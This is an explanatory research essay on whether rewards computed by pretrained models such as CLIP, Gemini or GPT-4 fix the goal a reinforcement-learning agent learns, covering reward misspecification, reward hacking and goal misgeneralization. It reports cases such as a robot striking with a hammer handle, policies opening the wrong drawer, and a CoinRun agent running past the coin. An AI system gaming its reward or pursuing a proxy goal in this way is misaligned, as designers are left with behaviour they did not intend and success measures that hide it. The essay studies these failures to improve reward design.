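# Do rewards from pretrained models fix what an agent learns to pursue, or only what it is asked to pursue?

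## What is the difference between specifying a goal and learning it?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot or a video game character, takes an action, its surroundings change, and a reward function turns the result into a number. Over many steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. People have usually written the reward function by hand, and they find it hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were sub-optimal.

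In the 2020s researchers began to specify rewards using pretrained models, which are models already trained on broad collections of text or images. Examples include CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, and large language models such as GPT-4. A pretrained reward is a reward signal that such a model computes, judges or writes. With one, an engineer can ask for a kneeling robot by typing "a humanoid robot kneeling", as Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues did in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), instead of writing a formula based on knee angles.

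Getting rewards from pretrained models is convenient. People also hope that it gets the goal right, but this hope conflates whether the reward describes what the designer wants with whether the agent ends up pursuing it.

### Policies and the situations they train in

The policy is the trained system that chooses actions from what it observes. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

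$$\text{return} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount. The reward function shapes the policy during training, but the trained policy usually runs without it. For example, a robot that has learned to open drawers turns camera images into motor commands without anyone computing a reward. Whatever goal the robot then seems to pursue depends on the trained network.

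Training cannot cover every situation, and the agent meets some situations often and others rarely. This mix is the training distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the situations the agent meets later differ from those in training, for instance when a household robot moves to a kitchen with a different layout.

Such a shift matters most when two goals have looked alike up to that point. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a simulated mouse in a maze. The designer's intended goal is for the mouse to reach the cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing situation, one in which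 pursuing the two goals leads to different behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact. Write $R$ for the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ when $R$ supplies the reward. A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return under $R$ by more than some set amount. The definition is lopsided on purpose. All it asks is whether chasing the proxy costs anything by the standard of the intended goal, because only then does training push against the proxy.

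### Two ways to go wrong

In outer misspecification, the fault is in the reward itself, which ranks outcomes differently from the designer's intent. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) gives an example from robot manipulation. A language model writes reward code for a hammering task, with one term for the hammering action and one for the nail's position. If the engineers keep whichever version of the code gets the nail in most reliably, they will favour versions that weight the nail's position heavily, and the robot may learn to strike with the handle.

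The handle trick is an instance of reward hacking, which means gaining high measured reward by exploiting an error in the reward, without doing what was intended. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal version, due to Skalse and colleagues: a reward is hackable if there are two policies such that it strictly prefers the one that the true reward ranks strictly lower. (In that literature "proxy" refers to the flawed reward, which is a different thing from a proxy goal.)

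The other failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward was correct in training but the policy capably pursues a different goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and that could learn the order in training by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of capability, so it does not count as goal misgeneralization. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently followed it around the obstacles, repeatedly incurred penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

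Shah and colleagues separate the two failures by comparing the designer's wishes, the blueprint (the reward actually used) and the resulting behaviour. Outer misspecification is a gap between wishes and blueprint, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between blueprint and behaviour. The division goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who named the two problems outer and inner alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They framed the inner problem more narrowly, for trained networks that themselves run a search guided by an explicit objective. Researchers disagree about whether the division is sound.

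The learned goal is the goal that best predicts what a capable policy does when candidate goals conflict. Saying that a policy "pursues" this goal describes its behaviour and implies nothing about its inner states. Shah and colleagues likewise do not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents' preferences are consistent enough to describe as a learned goal. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given shape and colour, then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object. On pairs held back from the fitting, these scores predicted which object the agent favoured about 90% of the time. The training reward did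 not require this consistency, so a learned goal seems to be a useful summary of these agents' behaviour, at least in a toy setting.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The levels varied a good deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

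The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It could still get through the obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place.

Either "run to the right" or "go to the wall" would explain this behavior. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So training on a single reward produced different proxies in the two networks, with the agent's actions following "run to the right" and the critic's estimates following "go to the wall".

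The usual retelling simplifies this result. The coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have. The failure also depended on the training levels. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

It is hard to blame the reward for this failure. It gave the agent 10 points for getting the coin, wherever the coin was, in both training and testing, and the agent scored badly in the test levels. The goal was already stated correctly, so a better statement of it would not have helped. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores highly when the reward is misspecified and poorly when the goal misgeneralizes.

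### How a pretrained model supplies a reward

Ni and colleagues sort the current methods into three families, by what the pretrained model contributes.

**Similarity scores.** CLIP has two parts, one for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or embedding, in the same space. Rocamonde and colleagues take the sentence $l$ that describes the task and a picture $\psi(s)$ of the current state $s$, and use the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as the reward:

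$$R(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

The better the picture fits the sentence, by CLIP's measure, the higher the number.

A judge is a pretrained model that scores or compares an agent's behaviour, to train or test it. The simplest judges give a yes-or-no answer. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Kwon and colleagues in which a language model reads a text summary of the agent's behaviour and returns a binary reward. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, use a finer scale for Google DeepMind's game-playing agent. Google's Gemini model rates a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, and 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts.

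Other judges only compare. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, found raw scores noisy and inconsistent, so they show the model two images and ask which one better achieves the goal. A preference is not yet a reward. To get one, they fit a function $r$ so that the model's choices come out as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison:

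$$P(\text{image 1 preferred to image 0}) = \frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(0)}+e^{r(1)}}$$

The fitted $r$ then serves as the reward at every step.

With generated reward code, a language model writes the reward function as a program, and the simulator runs it. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's code reads the positions and angles from the simulator and computes a rotation term, $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ measures how far the object is from the target orientation. The term equals 1 at a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows.

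Another term, based on the distance from the fingertips to the object, is a shaping term, an extra reward for intermediate progress that is meant to speed up learning. Apparently, the first version added the distance to the total reward, which, read literally, gives the hand more reward for staying away. In a later version, the term falls as the distance grows. Such corrections come from a search in which the system trains a policy on each candidate program, scores the policy with a task measure supplied by the benchmark's human designers, and asks GPT-4 to improve on the best program. Some of the intent therefore still comes from a hand-written measure.

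### Two claims and the evidence each would need

Supporters of pretrained rewards claim both that these rewards capture the designer's intent better than hand-written ones and that agents trained on them come to pursue the intended goal, even in situations unlike training. These claims are easy to confuse. Ni and colleagues, for example, write of both preference-aligned rewards and preference-aligned policies, but their main results are learning curves on the training tasks.

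CoinRun shows why specifying a goal correctly doesn't guarantee that the agent learns it. If a flawless judge replaced the 10-point rule and gave 10 points whenever the agent collected the coin, its rewards in the training levels would be identical to the rule's, because both are correct. The training algorithm could therefore return the same policy, the one that runs to the right. A real judge might also give partial credit along the way or differ in other ways that affect the outcome, but that has to be shown separately.

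To test the first claim, researchers can check whether the pretrained reward ranks behaviour as people would, and whether it does so better than a hand-written alternative. *RoboReward* (2026) reports evidence of this type. Its benchmark tests 22 vision-language models against human-verified labels for recordings of real robots, and in its experiments more accurate rewards led to better-performing policies. Success on the training tasks is also evidence for this claim, but it is indirect. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a reward may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress.

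None of that bears on the second claim. Testing that claim requires naming a plausible proxy goal, building a situation where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, confirming that the policy is still competent there, and observing which goal it follows. A new situation is not enough by itself. The SIMA Team trained their agent further on generated city scenes and found that it also improved on most of its tasks in natural landscapes it had not trained in. That is good evidence that skills carry over, but it would be evidence about goals only if some proxy that had worked in the cities would have produced the wrong behaviour in the landscapes.

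A fair test also needs a control agent trained in the same levels, with the same algorithm, but on a hand-written reward. If the control agent also goes to the coin, that behavior can't be attributed to the pretrained reward.

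## Do pretrained models state the designer's intent better than hand-written rewards?

A fair test of this claim needs a hand-written reward and a pretrained model's reward for the same task, plus an independent way to tell which is closer to what the designer meant. Few experiments have all three. Most compare one pretrained reward with another, so their main results are easy to misread.

"Better" is also ambiguous. A pretrained reward might save engineers work, it might produce agents that complete the task more often, or it might agree more closely with the designer about which behaviour is good. The savings in work seem real, though smaller than they first appear. Agents trained on pretrained rewards have sometimes done about as well as agents trained on hand-written ones, and rarely better. On agreement with intent, the most careful comparison so far favours a simple hand-written rule.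 (All of this concerns rewards that a model computes or judges. Generated reward code, such as Eureka's, is a separate case.)

### The CLIP rewards of 2023

Rocamonde and colleagues used the simplest form of the similarity score, the cosine between the embeddings of the task sentence and of a picture of the robot. The cosine is informative because CLIP was trained to make the embeddings of a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, and those of mismatched pairs point apart. The task sentence never changes, so it needs encoding only once, and CLIP stays fixed while the agent trains.

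A picture of a kneeling robot also contains a floor, a background and some lighting, and all of these affect its embedding. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction, which uses a second sentence, the baseline, to describe the scene without the task. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Scale the three embeddings to length 1 and call them $g$ for the goal sentence, $b$ for the baseline and $s$ for the picture. The line $L$ through $b$ and $g$ stands for the change from any robot to a kneeling one. The corrected reward moves $s$ part of the way towards its nearest point on that line, and only then compares it with $g$:

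$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the cosine again, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s-g\rVert^2 = 1 - s\cdot g$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, it ignores everything in the picture that does not lie along the line. That might discard something important, so the researchers tune $\alpha$, and they found that most intermediate values beat both extremes.

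They tried eight tasks with a simulated humanoid, using the plain cosine. The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts, and it never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the authors judged 100 attempts per task by eye, counting an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time. The paper concedes that this protocol is very basic and might be biased.

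These results include no comparison with hand-written rewards. For most of the poses no such reward existed, which was the reason for trying CLIP. The experiment therefore shows that one sentence can be enough to specify a pose, but it doesn't show how well a carefully written reward would have done.

Some of the failures probably come from CLIP. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and contrastive models like CLIP handle spatial relations badly. But standing on one leg may be impossible because the simulated feet are round.

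The size of the model mattered a great deal. Rocamonde and colleagues trained kneeling agents with four CLIP models, and the largest gave 100% success while the other three gave 0%. They also measured the quality of each reward directly, without training an agent, by its EPIC distance from human labels. For tasks like these the distance comes down to

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and labels that mark each state as kneeling or not kneeling. This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, while the success rate jumped from nothing to everything between the two largest. A reward can apparently get steadily better for some time before the agent shows any benefit.

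Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar trend at Google DeepMind. Their agents had to find, lift and move objects in a virtual house, or open apps on a simulated Android phone. They wanted a yes-or-no reward, so they compared the picture with the goal sentence and with a list of other goals. If $c(o,l)$ is the cosine between picture $o$ and sentence $l$, the share of the match that goes to the intended goal is

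$$p = \frac{e^{c(o,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{c(o,l')/\tau}},$$

where $l'$ runs over the list of goals and $\tau$ controls how sharply the best match stands out. The agent gets a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Increasing the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made this reward more accurate on recorded behaviour, and agents trained on the more accurate reward collected more true reward on goals held back from training. The true reward was the simulator's hand-written one, which the researchers used only for evaluation. They did not report training an agent on it, so this study, too, does not compare the two as training rewards. They saw a steady gap between CLIP's reward and the true one, but no reward hacking within their training budget.

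Both papers predicted that larger models would make better rewards. Researchers now mostly use raw CLIP similarity as a baseline for newer methods.

### How much work does a pretrained reward save?

Describing the lotus position in a sentence takes much less work than writing a reward formula for it. But Rocamonde and colleagues also had to change how the simulated scenes looked. In the simulator's original scene, the agent trained to kneel succeeded in 36% of attempts. Giving the robot and background more realistic colours raised this to 91%, and moving the camera raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, in which a car has to get up a hill, no agent learned anything useful until the researchers added textures to the car and the hill. They attribute this to CLIP being trained on photographs and working poorly on abstract graphics.

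Baumli and colleagues found that describing the goal as a finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", produced better rewards than phrasing it as a command, such as "Open [app]", presumably because captions on the internet are rarely written as commands. Their method also needs a list of alternative goals that are achievable in the environment.

Later methods removed some of this work and added other kinds. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) needed no changes to the scene. For real robots, however, researchers have increasingly stopped using general-purpose models without modification. *Robometer* (2026) describes the rewards from such models as often noisy or inconsistent, and instead trains a dedicated reward model on robot videos. It also uses comparisons between whole attempts as extra training data. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trains a reward model to estimate progress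 between two moments from several camera views, then adapts it to each new task with a single demonstration.

Training such a model requires many examples of failure, which are scarce because people mostly record robots succeeding. *RoboReward* creates them by pairing existing videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows success if that was the instruction, partial success if the instruction was "put the pepper on the shelf", and failure if it was "clean the pot". Cutting videos short gives more examples of incomplete work. The resulting training set has about 45,000 scored examples.

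A general reward model spreads that effort over many tasks, so the saving per task could still be large. These papers describe what engineers had to supply but not how long it took them, so the saving is plausible but hard to quantify.

### Do the resulting agents succeed more often?

GoalLadder has the most striking numbers, with an average success rate of about 95% against about 45% for the best competitor. The method works by ranking pictures. As the agent explores, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pictures of recent states with the best one found so far and picks whichever looks closer to the written goal. The winners enter a small pool, where Gemini compares them in pairs. Each picture has a rating like a chess player's. If two pictures have ratings $e_i$ and $e_j$, the first should win with probability

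$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{10^{e_i/C}}{10^{e_i/C}+10^{e_j/C}}.$$

The constant $C$ sets how much a given lead in rating affects the expected result. After each comparison, the ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected result. One wrong answer from Gemini therefore changes the ratings only a little, and a picture has to win repeatedly to stay at the top.

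The top picture becomes the target. A separate small network, trained on the agent's unlabelled observations, compresses each picture to 16 numbers. The agent's reward is the negative distance between the compressed versions of its current picture and the target. Every 5,000 steps, the system updates the target and recomputes the rewards for everything the agent has done so far.

The 45% is the result for RL-VLM-F, which also gets its preferences from a vision-language model, so the comparison is between two pretrained rewards. Both methods could query the model the same number of times, and Zakharov and Whiteson attribute RL-VLM-F's poor results partly to its needing more queries. The comparison is good evidence that ranking handles noisy answers efficiently, which is what they set out to show.

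The same experiments also include the hand-written reward that comes with each of the seven simulated tasks, called the "oracle". GoalLadder nearly matched it overall and clearly beat it on one task, opening a drawer, where the oracle agent sometimes learned to reach for the drawer without pulling the handle. Zakharov and Whiteson take this as a sign of how hard it is to design rewards by hand. They may be right, but it is also possible that the built-in reward ranks an open drawer highest, as intended, and still gives the agent too little help in discovering how to open it. The hand-written reward would then specify the goal correctly but be hard to learn from. With three training runs per method and only one such task, the evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

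Another approach uses video to estimate how much of a task is complete. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the percentage completed in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever happened in the video. Shuffling the frames after the first one reduced much of this bias, because the model could no longer base its estimates on the order alone.

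To score the estimates, the researchers checked whether sorting the frames by estimated progress recovered their original order. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median rank correlation was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the model first saw one worked example. This test assumes that later frames in an expert recording show more progress, which is reasonable for folding a dress but less so for stirring a pot. It also covers only tasks that experts performed correctly, so it provides little evidence about how a skilful performance of the wrong task would score.

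They then used the estimates to train real robots on seven tasks, giving more weight to the steps in human demonstrations that seemed to make progress. The experiment used no hand-written reward. In ten trials per task, the weighting did better than ordinary imitation on four tasks, the same on one and worse on two. In those two, the camera did not capture the relevant details clearly enough.

The experiments in *RoboReward* do use reinforcement learning on a real robot, and their rival is a person who watches each attempt and marks it as a success or not:

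| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate is from 20 trials. The large gap between the two models suggests that training on scored robot videos helps, though a person's judgement was still the best reward. For real robots, comparison with a person's judgement may be more relevant than comparison with a hand-written rule, since such a rule needs measurements of the scene that a camera image does not directly give.

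### Do the rewards agree more closely with intent?

An agent can succeed more often on a task even if its reward is still wrong about other things the designer cares about. The *RoboReward* benchmark directly measures how accurately models assign rewards on a scale from 1 to 5. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average, and the specially trained RoboReward 8B by 0.67. No model did well on every set of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, was off by about 0.4 points on one set and about 1.5 on another. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The benchmark includes no hand-written rewards, so it cannot show whether those or pretrained models' rewards are closer to the designer's intent.

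Small changes in wording also cause disagreement. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes vision-language reward models that give contradictory rewards to the same recorded attempt when the instruction is paraphrased. The designer's intent presumably does not change with the phrasing.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a fair test. It took a policy that could sometimes open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further with different rewards. One was Robometer's estimate of success from camera images. Another was the simulator's own completion signal, which is in effect a short hand-written rule about the position of the middle drawer. Besides successes, the paper counted failed attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

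The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained with the completion signal and 8.3% for the starting policy.

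The completion signal has an advantage here because it also defines success in the test, so it is always correct about success. But it does not refer to the upper drawer, so its definition did not guarantee its good result on wrong-drawer failures. The pretrained rewards were also wrong in a way that no designer would endorse and that an engineer watching only the success rate would have missed.

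Checking the reward's accuracy beforehand would not have helped much. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, close to chance. Most failures are attempts in which the robot achieves very little, and these are easy to score low, so the average hides the problem. Robometer's scores seem to depend on whether a drawer opened, but not on which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

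They explain the growth in wrong-drawer failures with a standard result. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then reweights each possible attempt $\tau$ by its reward:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When training is gentle ($\beta$ is large), a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures scored slightly below successes, but both were far above the overall average, so both became more common and attempts that achieved nothing became less common.

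Luo and colleagues also used this explanation to make predictions in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby as a decoy. In this task a decoy stack mostly takes the place of a correct one, so they compared the average scores of the two to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they disappeared. An engineer can run the same check on a new reward by labelling a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, which is much less work than labelling the 5,040 attempts in a training run.

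Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its original place, rendered the scene again and had Robometer score the new pictures. Success in the drawer task then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by an insignificant 1.9. So a pretrained reward can match the hand-written rule, but this repair requires a simulator that can move the objects back, and with such a simulator there is much less reason to judge from pictures.

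The mismatch was cruder in a nut-assembly task, where *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent only on the rewards of an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The model often signalled success too early. The agent's reward kept rising during training, but the agent never completed the task. This is ordinary reward hacking, and an engineer with access to the true success rate would notice it at once. The drawer case is harder to notice because success improves too.

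In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7 times while accuracy rose only 1.1 times. This is a warning about crude hand-written rules, but it isn't evidence against pretrained rewards, because no pretrained judge was involved.

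The same study does contain some evidence for pretrained judges. Yao and colleagues extended their rewards to check whether an answer was based on what the image showed. With a keyword check, the rate of reward hacking on safety questions rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, apparently because the model could collect the extra reward by naming objects. With a large vision-language model as the judge, the rate on chart questions fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This suggests that a pretrained judge is harder to exploit than a keyword list. However, the two checks were used on different kinds of question. The judge used in training was also the study's evaluator, so the fall on chart questions may partly reflect a policy that had learned to satisfy that particular model.

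### Why can an agent exploit a reward model that learned from a perfect signal?

For many methods, better judges would not be enough to fix these problems. Asking a person or a large model about every step of training is expensive, so engineers often collect a limited number of judgements and fit a reward model to them, as RL-VLM-F does. The agent then trains on the fitted model, which can be wrong in situations where it was trained on few examples, even if every judgement is perfect.

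Let $r^*$ be the perfect signal, $\hat r$ the fitted reward and $D$ the collection of behaviour on which the engineers obtained judgements. Fitting makes the average squared error small on that collection:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

Suppose an odd behaviour makes up one in a million of the examples, and the fitted reward overrates it by 10 points. This adds only $10^2/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.0001$ to the average squared error, which an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal. But training searches for the behaviour with the highest $\hat r$ rather than sampling from $D$. Since $\hat r$ equals $r^*$ plus the error, a large overestimate raises the score just as well as good behaviour does. If the search finds the odd behaviour, the agent may end up doing it all the time, and the average error on its behaviour is then 10 points.

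Luo and colleagues cite a more general result by Fluri and colleagues, that a learned reward with low prediction error can still produce a policy that scores badly on the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, where strong optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. It adds that when the judgements come from another AI model, the reward also inherits that model's blind spots. A pretrained reward can therefore be wrong both because the judgements it learned from were wrong and because it learned them imperfectly.

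An obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the agent's current behaviour and refit the reward model. This should work reasonably well when the behaviour changes gradually, because the reward model's mistakes show up in the agent's recent attempts. It is less reassuring for an agent that can plan, because such an agent could work out a high-scoring course of action and carry it out before anyone has judged anything similar.

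Keeping the agent close to its starting behaviour also helps, but only up to a point. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every stage that Luo and colleagues measured, so gentler training only delayed them. The fault involved a common behaviour, since the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven. The error went unnoticed because the average included so many easier cases.

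In all these examples, the reward incorrectly scores something the agent does, so they are cases of outer misspecification. A better reward model, or better data for it, could in principle fix them. CoinRun is different because its reward was correct in every level, including the ones where the agent ran past the coin.

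## Why can a correct reward leave the learned goal open?

The CoinRun agent earned points only by collecting coins, yet it learned to run to the right. This can happen because a reward function assigns a number to every possible transition (a situation, the agent's action and the situation that follows), but training uses only the numbers for transitions the agent goes through. If the intended goal and a proxy earn the same numbers on all of those transitions, the reward does not favour the intended goal.

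### How the reward reaches the policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one that trained the CoinRun agent, follow a policy gradient. Write $w$ for the weights of the policy network and $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. One attempt $\tau$ at the task is a sequence of situations and actions. If $P_w(\tau)$ is its probability and $G(\tau)$ its return, the policy's expected return is $J(w) = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest:

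$$\nabla_w J = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\,\nabla_w \log P_w(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The first equality holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The second holds because $\log P_w(\tau)$ is a sum with one term for each action and one for each response of the environment, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on $w$.

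The algorithm therefore needs no formula for how the environment works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason policy gradients work with physical robots and with reward models of human preferences.

Nobody can average over every possible attempt, so in practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample. For a single attempt of $T$ steps, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the estimate used by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm of this type:

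$$\hat g = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\,\hat G_t\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \hat G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows action $a_t$, and $\hat G_t$ is the sum of the discounted rewards from that point on. The more reward follows an action, the more the update raises that action's probability.

The reward function enters this formula only as the numbers $r_1, \dots, r_T$. Suppose two reward functions agree on every transition that can come up in training, and engineers train one policy on each, with the same starting weights and the same random numbers. The two policies make the same first attempts, receive the same rewards and get the same updates, so they are still identical for the second round of attempts, and so on until training ends. Different random numbers might produce a different final policy, but it would again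 be the same for both reward functions. The two reward functions therefore give the same distribution of trained policies, however much they differ on transitions that training never samples.

More elaborate algorithms do not change this. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton et al., 2000) showed how a learned estimate of future reward can help estimate the gradient. The CoinRun agent's training used such an estimate, called a critic, and also rescaled the rewards. But both the critic and the rescaling were based on the sampled rewards, so neither added any other information about the reward function.

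The transitions sampled in training also depend on the agent. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the gradient is an average over the current policy's attempts. So even within a training level, the reward has no effect in places the agent never goes.

### Different goals with identical rewards

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it got a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. "Reach the line" and "reach the yellow object" are different goals, but they produce exactly the same rewards in those mazes. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow objects, and the training rewards would have been the same either way.

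The same applies to a flawless pretrained judge of coin collection. It would correctly reward the CoinRun agent for collecting a coin on a ledge halfway through the level, but no such coin appears in the training levels, so that reward has no effect on the policy. Making a weaker judge more accurate on images of such coins might improve its benchmark score but would not change the trained agent.

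*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit on what anyone can infer about a reward function from one environment. Even an observer who knew the exact return of every attempt possible from the environment's starting states couldn't distinguish the reward from another that differs arbitrarily on transitions no attempt can reach. Comparisons between attempts wouldn't distinguish them either. Some differences on reachable transitions would also go unnoticed. For example, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is zero at the start, changes no return because the additions cancel over the attempt.

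They conclude that no guarantee is possible when engineers learn a reward in one environment and use it in another with very different reachable situations. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Pretraining on broad data is a plausible remedy, since it gives the reward model information about situations outside the agent's environment. But the policy still learns only from its own environment, so pretraining the reward model doesn't solve the same problem for the policy.

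In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this point about training in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies throughout training. If the goals diverge badly outside training, and the training procedure may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal outside training.

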